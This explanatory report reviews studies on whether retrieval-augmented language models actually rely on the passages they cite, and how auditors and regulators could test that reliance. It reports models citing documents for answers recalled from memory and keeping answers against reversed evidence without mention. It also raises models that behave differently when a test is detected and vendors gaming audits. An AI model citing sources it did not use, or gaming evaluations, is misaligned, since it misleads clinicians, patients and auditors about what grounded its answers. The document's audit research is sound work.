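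Abbas and colleagues argue that entailment checks must fail because a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer. This is convincing for ordinary answers, where the passage still contains the true value, but it doesn't explain the result here, because the cited passages contradicted the recalled claims. More likely, the checkers missed a changed date in text that otherwise matched. A better checker should have caught most of these claims, but only because the researchers had altered the passages to contradict them. With the original passages, a correct claim would pass whether it came from the passage or from the model's memory.

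### How one model decides to cite

Van Dort and Heuss copied internal signals in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct between a run with a relevant document and a run with an irrelevant one. Their results may explain why recalled claims receive citations so easily. When the question asked for the capital of Uganda, copying the signal at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or remove the citation, even though the question was identical in both runs.

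By the time the model processed that word, it had apparently marked the name as also appearing in the document. The mark then passed through the middle layers, where many components contributed. Disrupting just one of them could remove more than 60% of the model's tendency to cite, but no component could create a citation alone.

The best evidence that citing and answering are partly separate comes from a further experiment by van Dort and Heuss. When they made the components that promote citation 20% stronger, the model added more than 90% of the citations it had previously missed, and its answers hardly changed. The separation is not complete, because the same change also raised the share of correct answers from 55% to 64% on harder questions that needed several documents.

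If a model cites a page partly because the page mentions the subject of the question, it will cite a page about Uganda for an answer about Uganda even when the answer came from its training. Most pages that a search program retrieves mention the subject. But van Dort and Heuss did not test whether the model's answers came from its training, so this link to post-rationalisation is an inference.

### Looking for a sign of memory

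Abbas and colleagues also tested whether an auditor could detect recalled claims without editing anything. They scored several methods against the labels from their edited passages.

| Method | AUROC, where 0.5 is chance |
|---|---|
| Entailment check | 0.51 on average |
| ContextCite | 0.507, on Qwen2.5-7B only |
| Leave-one-out | 0.61 on average |
| Comparing whole sentences with and without the passages | 0.67 to 0.70 on average |
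| Comparing the disputed token with and without the passages | 0.79 on average |

ContextCite's result is consistent with the near-chance scores Trinh and colleagues found when they tried to separate new passages from those a model had already learned. However, both removal methods were built to measure the effect of removing text, and this test scored them on the effect of changing it.

The best method looks at the model's uncertainty just before it writes the disputed number. Abbas and colleagues measured uncertainty as entropy,

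*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*,

where the sum runs over the possible next tokens and *p* is the probability of each. Entropy is zero if the model is certain and grows as the probabilities spread out. The method compares the entropy with and without the passages. If the passages hardly reduce it, the model already had a firm answer, and the method treats the claim as more likely to have come from memory.

Suppose that with the guideline, the hospital assistant assigns a probability of 0.95 to "10 mg" and 0.05 to "20 mg", which gives an entropy of 0.20. If it learned the dose in training, it might assign 0.90 and 0.10 without the guideline, which gives an entropy of 0.33. The guideline then reduces the entropy by only 0.13. If it didn't learn the dose and assigns equal probabilities to 5, 10 and 20 mg, the entropy without the guideline is 1.10, and the guideline reduces it by 0.90.

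The reduction of 0.13 shows that the model knew the dose, but it would be the same whether the model recalled the dose or copied it from the page. The method therefore tracks what a model knew rather than what it used. Auditors most need the method for claims that a model could also produce without passages. Most such claims from Qwen2.5-7B still followed the edit, and the method's AUROC on them was 0.651, compared with 0.812 on claims the model could not produce alone.

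Its average of 0.79 also somewhat overstates how well the method works unaided, because the researchers specified which number was in dispute. When the method had to scan every number in the answer, its AUROC on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.760 to 0.668.

Probabilities computed only with the passages present were useless on five of the six models, and the sixth produced too few recalled claims to interpret its result. The researchers didn't test methods that read a model's hidden states, which may contain more information. Brink and colleagues' probes scored 0.77 to 0.81 on a different measure when the model's memory conflicted with the passage.

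Another approach is to ask the model what it used. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested this on eleven frontier models, which Abbas and colleagues could not include because their method needs token probabilities. Each model received a question with a user's suggested answer, gave its own answer, then stated what it had relied on. The researchers counted a suggestion as influential if the model adopted it but gave the same answer in at most one of four runs without it.

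Balanced accuracy, the average of the scores on influential and non-influential suggestions, ranged from 0.50 to 0.66, where guessing gives 0.50. Nine of the models acknowledged only 1% to 31% of the influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71% of them, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that made no difference.

Training can make models much better at reporting their use of information. Zhou and colleagues trained four small open models on the results of reruns without the information, and the models' balanced accuracy rose to between 0.85 and 0.90. On longer passages that argued for a wrong answer, one of these models improved from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84. The results for frontier models concern users' suggestions rather than retrieved documents, so they don't show how well those models report their use of a guideline. Zhou and colleagues recommend models' reports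 as a supplement to such reruns, not a replacement.

### When a flag is worth raising

A hospital could use an imperfect detector to flag suspicious claims, but whether this pays depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let a false alarm cost 1 and a missed recalled claim cost *c*. If a share *P* of the flagged claims really came from memory, which is the detector's precision, the average gain from a flag is

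*Pc* − (1 − *P*) = *P*(1 + *c*) − 1.

A flag therefore does more good than harm only if *P* is greater than 1/(1 + *c*). If both mistakes are equally harmful, precision has to exceed 0.5. The highest precision Abbas and colleagues observed was 0.45, for Qwen2.5-14B. At that precision, 45 of every 100 flags would be right and 55 wrong, so flagging would do more harm than good.

If a miss counts three times as much as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 0.25, and the same 100 flags give a gain of 135 − 55 = 80. At that ratio, flagging cut the weighted total of misses and false alarms by 32% for Qwen2.5-14B and by less than 8% for two other models. It didn't reduce the total for the remaining three.

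In a hospital, failing to flag a claim that came from memory is probably worse than a false alarm, because a needless check takes a minute and an outdated dose can harm a patient. But the detector matters less when misses are much worse than false alarms. For Qwen2.5-14B, 13.3% of claims came from memory, so flagging every claim is better than flagging none once a miss is more than about 6.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

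Anyone who receives a flag also needs a way to check whether it is right. A pharmacist who opens the cited page will usually find that it supports the claim, but that doesn't show whether the flag was right. The flags would be more useful for choosing which answers to rerun with an altered document.

### Should a good system resist the edit?

The edited passages contain falsehoods, and a good system should reject some of them. Qwen2.5-7B followed an edited passage and dated the first iPhone to 1967. Answering 2007 would have been more sensible, but the test would have counted that answer as recalled, even if the model had first taken the date from the original passage. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that their test partly measures resistance to contradicting evidence. They consider the edits of two to five years the fairest because those dates are plausible, and those edits gave the lowest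 rates, 4.6% and 8.5%.

A model can follow a document and warn that it may be wrong in the same answer. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, Qwen2.5-14B gave the edited year, 2029, cited the passages, and added that the dates seemed unusually high and might be wrong. It gave this kind of warning in 140 cases, about a quarter of its total, while the other five models combined did so only six times. Most of these cases involved an ordinary past year, so impossible dates don't explain most of the warnings. Even with the smallest edits, Qwen2.5-14B gave a warning 43 times.

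For a doctor, an answer that gives the edited value while objecting to it is probably the best response to a wrong page, because it includes both what the page says and a warning that the page may be mistaken. It also gives an auditor unusually clear evidence that the model read the page and remembered something different. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as following the passages. Leaving them out would raise the model's memory rate from 13.3% to 20.0%. When three annotators labelled 120 of this model's answers, their majority view matched the automatic label in 82.8% of cases, and most of the disagreements were over answers of this kind.

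Other small models rarely correct a false passage from memory. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), three of them repeated a planted wrong name in 59.6% of their answers and gave the right one from memory in 4.3%. Frontier models varied widely in *When Context Misleads* (2026). When choosing between the facts and a misleading prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol kept to the facts 55% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash only 14%. This gap suggests that one frontier model's result would be a poor guide to another's. However, the prompts misled mainly through worked examples rather than retrieved documents, so the figures don't predict how either model would treat an edited guideline.

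### How far the results reach

Abbas and colleagues measured their rates on open models with at most 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial models. The upward trend within the Qwen family suggests that larger models may answer from memory more often, but nobody has measured this with the same method.

The method also needs a number that appears in both the answer and the passages. About 70% of answers in the main question set had one, but only 16.5% and 21.8% did in two sets with longer explanations or lists. Those two sets produced a combined seven recalled claims. The method can't test whether a contract clause is enforceable or whether a patient's history justifies a longer stay, because neither answer is a number.

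Between 19% and 24% of cases were undecided, so the reported rates are quite uncertain. For Qwen2.5-14B, about 125 of roughly 545 cases were undecided. The model's rate would be about 10% if none of those answers came from memory and about 33% if all of them did. The true rate is probably somewhere in between, but the published 13.3% applies to all cases only if the undecided ones resemble the others.

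### What the results mean for each view

People who consider a checked citation sufficient can accept these results, because their argument depends on whether the claim is true and supported. But the results rule out using the citation as evidence of what a decision was based on. If an insurer's tool cites the physiotherapist's note when it approves 14 days of rehabilitation, the citation is almost no evidence that the tool complied with California's rule.

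Altering a document looks like a more promising way to measure its influence than deleting it, because the answer can't match both the changed value and the one the model learned in training.

If a model can't produce a claim without the passages, the claim probably came from them. Of the 205 such claims from Qwen2.5-7B, 199 changed to match the passage when it was edited. The other six suggest that a model can fail to recall a fact when asked directly and still recall it in another prompt. A claim that the model could have recalled may still have come from the passages, because most of those claims also changed to match the edit.

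Small details of the prompt changed the results, which strengthens the case for recording the process. Adding four worked examples more than doubled the share of answers that came from memory. If an auditor reran a bank's assistant with the right file but without the examples in its original prompt, the assistant could therefore rely on the file much more than it did when the bank made its decision.

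## Can tests with altered evidence vouch for a deployed system?

Rerunning a system on altered documents is the most direct way to test reliance, and researchers have tried it in biology, law and medicine. These tests can show how a particular system tends to treat its evidence, but they can't certify that any particular past answer relied on a document. Their results may also stop applying when the model, its instructions or the documents change.

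### Why one run is not enough

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, prove that no score based on a single run can establish reliance, however closely the scorer examines that run. The proof has five steps:

1. Take any run in which a system receives evidence *E*, carries out some steps and gives an answer *a*.
2. Choose an edit after which the evidence supports a different answer, *b*.
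3. Imagine a system that repeats the run exactly when it receives *E*, but answers *b* when it receives the edited evidence.
4. Imagine another system that also repeats the run exactly on *E*, but still answers *a* after the edit.
5. On *E*, the two systems produce the same steps and the same answer, so any score based on that run is the same for both. Only one of them follows the evidence, so the score can't show whether a system does.

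An assistant that reads the 10 mg dose in the guideline and one that recalls it from memory could be impossible to tell apart, even for an expert who read every step.

This is consistent with the bank-balance example, in which a single answer containing $4,317.62 showed that the figure came from outside the model's memory. The proof covers every possible system, including one with that balance already built in. The auditor can rule that system out because the bank statement is newer than the model, which is a fact about the system's history that the run doesn't contain.

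The proof covers scores based on the answer and the visible steps, but not probes that read a model's hidden states. Even with probes, researchers still need experiments with altered passages to find out what a probe detects.

### Harmless, withdrawn and reversed evidence

Zhang and Li therefore run the same system on several versions of the evidence. They use three kinds of edit:

- a harmless edit, such as reordering the data, after which the answer should stay the same;
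- a withdrawal, which removes the evidence needed to answer;
- a reversal, which makes the evidence support a different answer.

For each question, they chose in advance a statistic that determines the answer, then recalculated it on every edited file. Without this check, an unchanged answer might only mean that the edit hadn't changed which answer the data support.

Their main measure, evidence-grounded accuracy, is the share of runs that meet all of these conditions:

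1. The system answers correctly with the original data.
2. After the withdrawal, it changes its answer or says that the data can't settle the question.
3. After the reversal, it gives the answer that the edited data support.

They report the effect of harmless edits separately.

Suppose the hospital's assistant receives both the current edition of the guideline, which gives a standard dose of 10 mg, and the superseded edition, which gives 20 mg. An auditor makes the harmless edit by reordering the passages. She makes the withdrawal by removing the standard dose from both editions, and the reversal by swapping the two doses, so that the current edition gives 20 mg and the superseded one 10 mg.

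| Assistant | Original | Reordered | Dose removed | Doses swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the current guideline | 10 mg | 10 mg | Says the dose is missing | 20 mg |
| Uses the current guideline, but falls back on memory | 10 mg | 10 mg | 10 mg | 20 mg |
| Always recalls the dose | 10 mg | 10 mg | 10 mg | 10 mg |

Evidence-grounded accuracy credits only the assistant in the top row. That seems too strict if the hospital mainly wants to know whether an assistant will follow the next revision, because the assistant in the middle row would follow it too. The middle assistant's fault is filling a gap from memory without telling the doctor. The hospital would learn more from separate results for withdrawal and reversal.

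The measure can also be too lenient. If the auditor removed the dose only from the current edition, the assistant might use the superseded one and answer 20 mg. This would count as a suitable reaction because the answer changed, although the outdated dose could harm a patient. Zhang and Li also report a stricter version, which requires the system to say that the evidence is insufficient.

When the doses are swapped, neither looks absurd, because both have appeared in real guidelines. But the model may have learned both in training. A new but believable figure, such as 15 mg, would avoid this problem.

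### Correct answers that did not follow the data

Zhang and Li tested AI agents that can write and run code on 18 multiple-choice questions about single-cell data, which record how active each gene is in individual cells. The questions came from published studies, so the models could have learned many of the answers in training.

Three Claude models averaged 95% accuracy with the data and 83% without it. Their evidence-grounded accuracy was 41%. The table gives results for each model, including two from OpenAI.

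| Model | Accuracy with data | Accuracy without data | Followed the reversal | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

The two models that answered every question correctly had the lowest evidence-grounded accuracy, and the least accurate model, Haiku, had the highest. With so few models, this could be chance. Part of Haiku's lead came from cases where it changed its answer after evidence was withdrawn but did not say that anything was missing.

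One question asked which gene the original researchers had used to identify endothelial cells, which line blood vessels. The answer was PECAM1. When Zhang and Li deleted PECAM1 from the data, Claude Opus 5.5 noticed that the gene was missing and chose it anyway as "the only option left". They also swapped its values with those of another gene, PAX7, so that the data pointed to PAX7. In 11 of the 16 runs on this question, the agent still answered PECAM1.

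The multiple-choice format partly explains this, because an agent can rule out the other options even when the evidence for the right one is gone. When the researchers added an option saying that the data were insufficient, the Claude models' score for repeating the original answer after a withdrawal fell from 77% to 31%.

Keeping the original answer is harder to justify when the evidence was reversed, because the data then supported another option on the list. The Claude models followed the reversal in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. Most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict. One agent did decide that a column of data must be mislabelled, much as a scientist might reasonably distrust data that contradict established biology.

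The 41% is still not an estimate of how many answers came from the data. In about one in five correct runs, the agents kept their answer when the data was withdrawn but changed it to match the reversed data, like the assistant in the middle row of the dose table. The agents may well have used the original data in those runs.

### Hiding the names

An agent might ignore reversed data because it can't analyse them, or because it relies on its memory instead. To separate these explanations, Zhang and Li replaced every gene name in ten of the questions with a code, in both the data and the text. The evidence stayed the same, but the models could no longer connect most of it with what they had learned in training.

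For the Claude models, accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to chance. Accuracy with data only fell from 94% to 91%, so the models could still do the analysis. They followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58% with the real names, and evidence-grounded accuracy rose from 39% to 69%.

This is good evidence that memory had been competing with the data, but it isn't conclusive, because codes also remove clues that might make an agent suspect an edit. And in the main experiment, runs followed a reversal slightly more often when the model could answer the question without data (62%) than when it couldn't (57%). If memory were competing with the data, we would expect the opposite.

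A hospital could try something similar by replacing the drug's name with a code in both the guideline and the question. If the assistant follows altered doses much more often with the code than with the real name, its memory of the drug was probably interfering with its use of the guideline. The coded test doesn't show how well the assistant follows the guideline in ordinary use, where doctors type the real name.

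An auditor who uses a language model to grade the results should also have it grade against the edited evidence. Zhang and Li gave Claude Opus 5.5 the original answer key and asked it to grade runs on reversed data. An agent that followed the data outscored one that ignored them only about 12% of the time, counting ties as half. When they told the model that matching the key was not enough, this rose to 83%.

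### Replacing the legal authority

Readers of a legal answer tend to treat the statute or precedent it names as the reason for its conclusion. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested this assumption on seven open-weight models of 8 to 70 billion parameters, with about 30 cases per condition. They kept the facts of each case fixed and replaced the authority. For example, a model decided whether a state had violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, and then whether, on the same facts, it had violated the prohibition of torture under Article 3.

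The right authority appeared in 66.7% to 100% of the models' outputs. This is an easy test to pass, because the instructions required an authority and the question usually contained the right one. The models' verdicts changed much less consistently.

| Task | What the researchers replaced | Verdict changed, all cases | Verdict changed, where the correct verdicts differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| European human rights cases | The Convention article | 31.0–58.6% | 21.4–53.3% |
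| US Supreme Court cases | The area of law | 30.0–76.7% | 33.3–66.7% |
| Confidentiality agreements | The contractual obligation | 43.3–50.0% | 50.0–66.7% |
| Choosing a precedent's holding | The precedent's name | 0.0–21.7% | Not tested |

The ranges run from the lowest model to the highest, and not every model took every test.

An unchanged verdict can be correct, because the same facts may violate both articles or neither. The last column therefore includes only cases in which the two correct verdicts differ, so a model that always answered correctly would score 100% there.

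The low figures for precedents are weak evidence of a fault. In that task, the model read an excerpt from a US decision and chose which of five statements gave the holding of a case that the excerpt cited. The researchers changed only the case's name, to "Doe v. Roe". The rest of the excerpt could still show which holding was right, so even a careful lawyer might give the same answer after the change.

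Even in the last column, a verdict can fail to change because the model got one of the two questions wrong. Suppose a model answers each question correctly 80% of the time and its errors are independent. Its verdicts will differ when it gets both right or both wrong, which happens in

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

of cases. The models were 57.7% to 76.7% accurate on the confidentiality agreements, so ordinary legal errors could explain most of the shortfall there. They don't explain it as well in the human rights cases. Qwen3-8B was 88.9% accurate, which by the same calculation would give about 80%, but its verdict changed in only 48.1% of cases. This comparison is rough because Sadhu and colleagues measured accuracy on only one of the two articles and on a different sample.

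In the human rights cases, rewording the question without altering its meaning also changed 13.8% to 23.3% of verdicts, so a changed verdict does not always mean that the model was applying the new authority.

In three of the four tasks, the researchers changed the question rather than a legal text supplied with it. To test reliance on a document, a law firm could keep the question the same and change the time limit in the supplied statute.

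### Findings that matter only in combination

Diagnosis often depends on several findings together, and changing them one at a time can miss their combined effect. In *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) selected eight findings from each of 500 patient cases and ran five small open-weight models on all 256 combinations of those findings.

Write *v* for how strongly a model prefers a diagnosis to its closest rival. For two findings A and B, the interaction is

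*v*(A and B) − *v*(A) − *v*(B) + *v*(neither).

If the preference is 0 with neither finding, 1 with either alone and 5 with both, the interaction is 3, because the two findings together raise the preference by 5 and their separate effects add up to only 2.

Five medical reviewers examined 130 strong interactions, mostly between two or three findings. They judged 111 clinically valid, 8 questionable and 11 invalid. All 11 invalid interactions came from a group in which the absence of a symptom or risk seemed to support a diagnosis. For example, a model's support for Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, rose when the patient had not travelled recently.

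Leave-one-out testing found none of the 11 clinically implausible patterns, and testing pairs of findings found four. The selection method partly explains this result, because Liao and colleagues had drawn all 11 from a search of combinations of up to three findings. Still, an auditor who tests one finding at a time can miss such a pattern. The researchers deliberately chose strong and suspicious interactions, so 11 out of 130 is not an error rate.

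They also found that the way an auditor removes evidence matters. Deleting "no chest pain" from a record leaves a gap that may itself affect the answer, which is different from telling the model that the patient has chest pain. When the researchers replaced findings with "not specified" instead of deleting them, the number of suspicious interactions per case fell from 1.38 to 0.15 for BioMistral, but only from 2.38 to 2.17 for Qwen2.5-7B. Most of BioMistral's apparent misuse of evidence may therefore have come from the deletions.

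A finding can also strongly affect a model's confidence without changing its answer. One patient had a family history of myasthenia gravis, a muscle disease. Removing that history cut Qwen's preference for that diagnosis by 9.50 on a logarithmic scale, but the diagnosis still ranked first. For BioMistral, a smaller drop of 6.13 put another diagnosis first.

### Changing the stated reasons for a decision

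When a system gives reasons for a decision, an auditor can change the facts behind those reasons and see whether the decision changes. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) applies this test to systems that match patients with clinical trials. If a system rejects a patient because the trial accepts only stage IV cancer, a language model edits the record to say the cancer is stage IV. Another model checks that the edit removes the stated obstacle without creating a new one, and the system then decides again.

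The decision changed in only 26.6% to 65.0% of the checked cases, depending on the system. When it stayed the same, the stated reason may not have affected it, or the explanation may have omitted another reason. Either way, a patient who acted on the explanation would still be turned away.

A clinician then reviewed a sample of the edits without knowing which system had made the decision or whether it had changed, and judged about 80% of them valid. Invalid edits don't necessarily distort the result. Suppose the decision changed in *F* cases and stayed the same in *N*, and the clinician accepts a share *p* of the edits in the first group and *q* in the second. The corrected rate is

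*pF* / (*pF* + *qN*).

If *p* and *q* are equal, this is the same as the original rate, *F* / (*F* + *N*), so the bad edits change the rate only if they are more common in one group than in the other.

In the paper's own system, VERDICT, a language model turns the trial's rules and the patient's record into logical formulas. A conventional program then makes the decision, as in Simpson and colleagues' work, and finds the smallest set of facts that would have to change to reverse it. Changing those facts in the formulas always reverses the decision, but this guarantee doesn't extend to the patient's actual notes, because the language model may misread them. On one benchmark, VERDICT disagreed with the official answer in 59 of 363 cases. The researchers traced 10 of these to misread text and 31 to the way VERDICT filled in missing information.

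These tests used only synthetic patient records and covered only changes from ineligible to eligible. A hospital would also want to know whether the system correctly stops recommending a trial when, for example, a patient's kidney function gets worse.

### Removing cited values from children's records

*Agentic LLM Reasoning in Pediatric Diabetes Outcome Prediction from Multimodal Medical Records* (Palacios, Qi and colleagues, 2026) combined a citation check with tests of influence. The paper's system, Cedar, uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 to predict outcomes for children with diabetes 24 months after diagnosis, and lists the values in the record that it reasoned from. All but 4 of the 70,246 values it cited matched the record.

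The researchers then hid parts of the record in 110 cases. When Cedar's model was given only the cited values, the predicted probability moved by an average of 0.05, so those values were nearly enough to reproduce the prediction. Hiding a single cited value moved the probability by 0.10 or more for only 8% of cited values in type 2 diabetes and 5% in type 1. Hiding the ten most important values together moved it by 0.32 on average, about five times as much as hiding ten random values (0.065).

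This is good evidence that Cedar relied on the cited values as a group. But the researchers only hid values. They could also have reversed some, for example by turning a steady rise in a child's blood sugar into a steady fall, to see whether the prediction moved in the right direction.

Relying on real values didn't make Cedar's mistakes easier to spot. Two specialists read only its citations and reasoning for 63 cases, without seeing the predicted probability, and said which prediction the citations and reasoning supported. Cedar was wrong in 31 of those cases, and in 29 of them at least one specialist reached the same wrong conclusion.

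### From a system's rate to one answer

A rate for a whole system can hide large differences between types of question. In the biology tests, the Claude models followed reversed evidence in 81% of runs on questions about which cells a gene is active in. On questions about how a gene's activity differs between conditions, they followed it in only 17% of runs, although there were just two such questions. So if a bank's assistant follows altered files in 90% of audit cases, the chance that it relied on a particular borrower's file may be lower than 90%, if her application is of a type on which the assistant follows files less often.

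An auditor can learn more about a disputed answer by altering the evidence behind it. Suppose an insurer's tool approved the usual 14 days of rehabilitation, and the physiotherapist's note also recommended 14. The auditor could change the recommendation to 21 days throughout the record and run the tool ten times. If it approves 21 days every time, its decision for this patient changes with the record. That would be good evidence of compliance if a court interprets California's rule as a test of whether a different record would have changed the decision.

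It still wouldn't show where the original 14 came from. The tool may use the note only when the note differs from the usual figure, and the original note gave that figure.

Repeated runs of the same test can also give different results. On the PECAM1 question, GPT-5.6 Terra followed the reversal in two runs and kept the original answer in the third. If a hospital's assistant varies like this, an auditor can estimate how often it follows the guideline but can't tell whether it did so for a particular patient's answer.

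Zhang and Li's proof also extends to any fixed set of edits. Two systems could behave identically on the original evidence and on every edit in an audit, then differ on the next real change. To apply the results more widely, the auditor must assume the system will treat new changes like the ones in the test. That is a fair assumption for another change of dose in the same format, but a riskier one for a new age limit or exception. In the guideline tests by Zeng and colleagues, even the strongest model sometimes recognised a change without fully incorporating it.

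### Edits that a model can spot

A model may treat altered evidence differently if it detects the alteration. While Zhang and Li were developing their tests, one agent detected a swap from a file name left inside a compressed file. They then passed every file, including the originals, through the same program to remove such traces.

Implausible values can also reveal an edit, which may be why models relied on memory more often when Abbas and colleagues moved a date further. But implausibility doesn't fully explain why models don't follow some edits. In the biology tests, the Claude models followed reversals that looked biologically ordinary in 67% of runs, only slightly more than the 61% for all reversals.

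Good edits are hard to produce in bulk. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) asked six models to make one small, realistic change to a medical exam question so that a different answer became correct. Only 25.3% of 900 attempts passed an automatic check. Some failed because the model's own answer didn't change, so the figure reflects how the models answered as well as how good the edits were.

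One of the successful edits shows what to aim for. The question asked for a first dose of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, for a patient weighing 50 kg. The correct dose was

60 × 50 × 0.5 = 1,500 units.

Changing the weight to 100 kg doubles the correct answer to 3,000. The change is realistic and affects one fact, and the new answer is easy to calculate.

Real revisions to guidelines avoid many of these problems. When a committee changes a dose, a hospital can ask the system the same questions with the old edition and with the new one. The text reads naturally because the committee wrote it, and the correct answers are known. But only a few recommendations change at a time, and a model trained after the revision may have learned the new dose in training.

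A model could also follow documents more closely when a question looks like a test, and its output might not mention this. A vendor that knew the test's format could train a model to do well on it. Keeping the edits secret and mixing the edited cases with ordinary questions would make both problems less likely.

### When the instructions or the documents change

A small change in a system's instructions can alter how much it relies on documents. In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 15 systems passages in which they had changed one statement to support a wrong answer. They counted how often a system that had answered correctly without documents switched to that wrong answer.

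On one set of trivia questions, GPT-5.6 adopted the wrong answer about 20% of the time when its instructions made the documents the main source of truth, even if they seemed mistaken. When the instructions let it use its own knowledge, the rate was about 8%. Averaged over all 15 systems, the stricter instructions raised the rate by 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points, depending on the question set. On average, the altered statement had the most effect near the end of the text and the least in the middle.

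A bank that tests its assistant under one set of instructions therefore can't assume the same result after rewriting them. Choosing instructions just to raise the score would also be unwise. In a separate test of two small models, the stricter instructions raised the adoption of wrong answers by 14.0 and 9.7 percentage points, but did not clearly increase how often accurate documents corrected the models' own mistakes.

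Changing the document collection can have similar effects even if the model and instructions stay the same. If a hospital adds a drug list that repeats the guideline's 10 mg dose, altering the guideline alone no longer reverses the evidence. The search program may also start returning the drug list instead of the guideline.

To test for this, an auditor has to put the altered guideline into the collection and let the system search for it, instead of pasting the passage into the prompt. She should use a separate copy of the collection, because a doctor using the live system during the test could receive the false dose.

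## What regulators could reasonably demand

Regulators could reasonably require organisations to keep complete records, test whether their systems follow altered documents, and rerun disputed cases. No current method can prove that each answer relied on its documents, so regulators could not reasonably require such proof. The requirements should depend on how the system is used. A clinic that looks up doses might need only good records and a vendor with published error rates, while an insurer whose tool prepares decisions about care should have to do much more.

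### Records that allow a replay

The least demanding duty regulators could impose is to keep everything needed to rerun the query behind an old answer. Storage is cheap, and an organisation that runs its own search program already has the data. One that buys a finished assistant can ask for the data in its contract. These records can prove that a document never reached the model, but they can't prove that the model used a document it received.

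An organisation can formally comply and still be unable to replay any of its old answers, for example because its log lists the documents but not the passages, or because the provider has withdrawn the model. An inspector can check this by choosing 20 old answers and asking the organisation to rebuild the inputs and run them again.

Two unfinished standards are meant to cover logging in more detail than Article 12 of the EU's AI Act. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) reported in June that the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft and that its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, had reached the enquiry stage. Once the European standard is harmonised, companies that follow it would be presumed to comply with the Act.

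An earlier draft of the international standard did not clearly cover retrieved passages. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German technical association, says the draft called for logging during routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention. It mostly listed error details, such as codes, severity, retries and recovery, along with timestamps and component identifiers. But the software registers no error when a model recalls a dose from memory and cites the guideline anyway. The draft also called for log entries to be linked to data flows so that others could audit the system's behaviour, which a regulator could read as including the passages. It set no fixed format, so a medical or financial regulator that wants the passages kept should say so in its own rules.

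The same draft advised long-term storage only for logs with a regulatory or legal purpose. A regulator could therefore set the storage period to match the time limit for complaints. That could be much longer than the AI Act's general minimum of six months.

### Published error rates for citations

A regulator could also require vendors to publish how often their products' citations fail to support the claims attached to them. This requires only the answers and their sources, and a model judge can do most of the checking. The published rate helps a hospital compare products, although it doesn't measure whether the answers relied on the documents supplied.

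Vendors can easily manipulate these rates by choosing simple questions, leaving out refusals, or checking each claim against all the supplied text instead of the passage it cites. Checking against all the text more than doubled Claude Opus 5's score in the test on heart disease and diabetes guidelines. A useful rule would specify the questions, what counts as a claim, which text to check it against and how to treat refusals. It would also require the same check on text written by professionals, since their citations fail too.

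Regulators have no ready-made measure to adopt. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that technical research measures faults such as hallucination and bias, while governance research measures neither human oversight nor people's means of redress. General testing standards may not help much either. The US standards agency NIST has outlined a proposed standard for testing AI, but it does not expect the draft to recommend specific methods, because they are changing quickly. *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), from the industry-supported Frontier Model Forum, welcomed the effort and agreed that rigorous testing is essential to trust. A high-level standard makes sense for AI in general, but health and credit regulators would still have to write their own tests.

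### Tests with altered documents

Regulators could also impose a stronger duty to test the system on altered documents before release and again after changes. The resulting failure rate is evidence about reliance for the version and range of questions tested. The tester needs a copy of the system and its document collection, but not the model's probabilities or weights.

Most of the effort goes into writing good edits. Only about a quarter of the model-written edits in the study by Purkayastha and colleagues passed an automatic check. At that rate, 300 usable tests would take about 1,200 attempts. Having a pharmacist spend ten minutes checking each usable test would add 50 hours. A vendor or hospital group can manage this, but a single clinic probably can't. It would be fairer to have the vendor run the large test and the clinic run a small one on its own documents.

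The tester also has to define failure in advance. An assistant that keeps the old dose while citing the altered page has clearly failed. One that gives the new dose and warns that it looks unusual should pass. One that declines to follow the page and tells the doctor why should arguably pass too, because the doctor then knows about the conflict.

A full test after every change would be impractical for a hospital that adds documents daily. A workable rule might require a full test whenever the model, the instructions or the search program changes. When a guideline changes, the hospital could test only the questions that the revision affects, comparing the answers the system gives with the old and new editions.

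The California Department of Insurance already tells insurers that they must periodically review their tools' performance, use and outcomes, and describe the tools' use and oversight in their written procedures. The department does not specify in its guidance what a review should involve, so it could ask for tests with altered patient records, perhaps without a new statute.

### How many tests are enough

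Suppose a system fails in a share *r* of cases. If the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is

(1 − *r*)ⁿ.

The 95% upper bound is the value of *r* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

If the true rate were higher than this, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time.

| Tests with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
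|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

With 6 failures in 300 tests, the observed failure rate is 2%, and the exact 95% interval runs from 0.7% to 4.3%. A vendor could not use this result to show that its failure rate is below 3%, nor could a regulator use it to show that the rate is above 1%.

The calculation assumes that the organisation reports every test. If the true failure rate is 1%, a batch of 300 will show no failures about 5% of the time. A vendor that runs ten separate batches has a 40% chance of getting at least one with no failures, and it could publish only that one. Vendors should therefore have to register each test before they run it.

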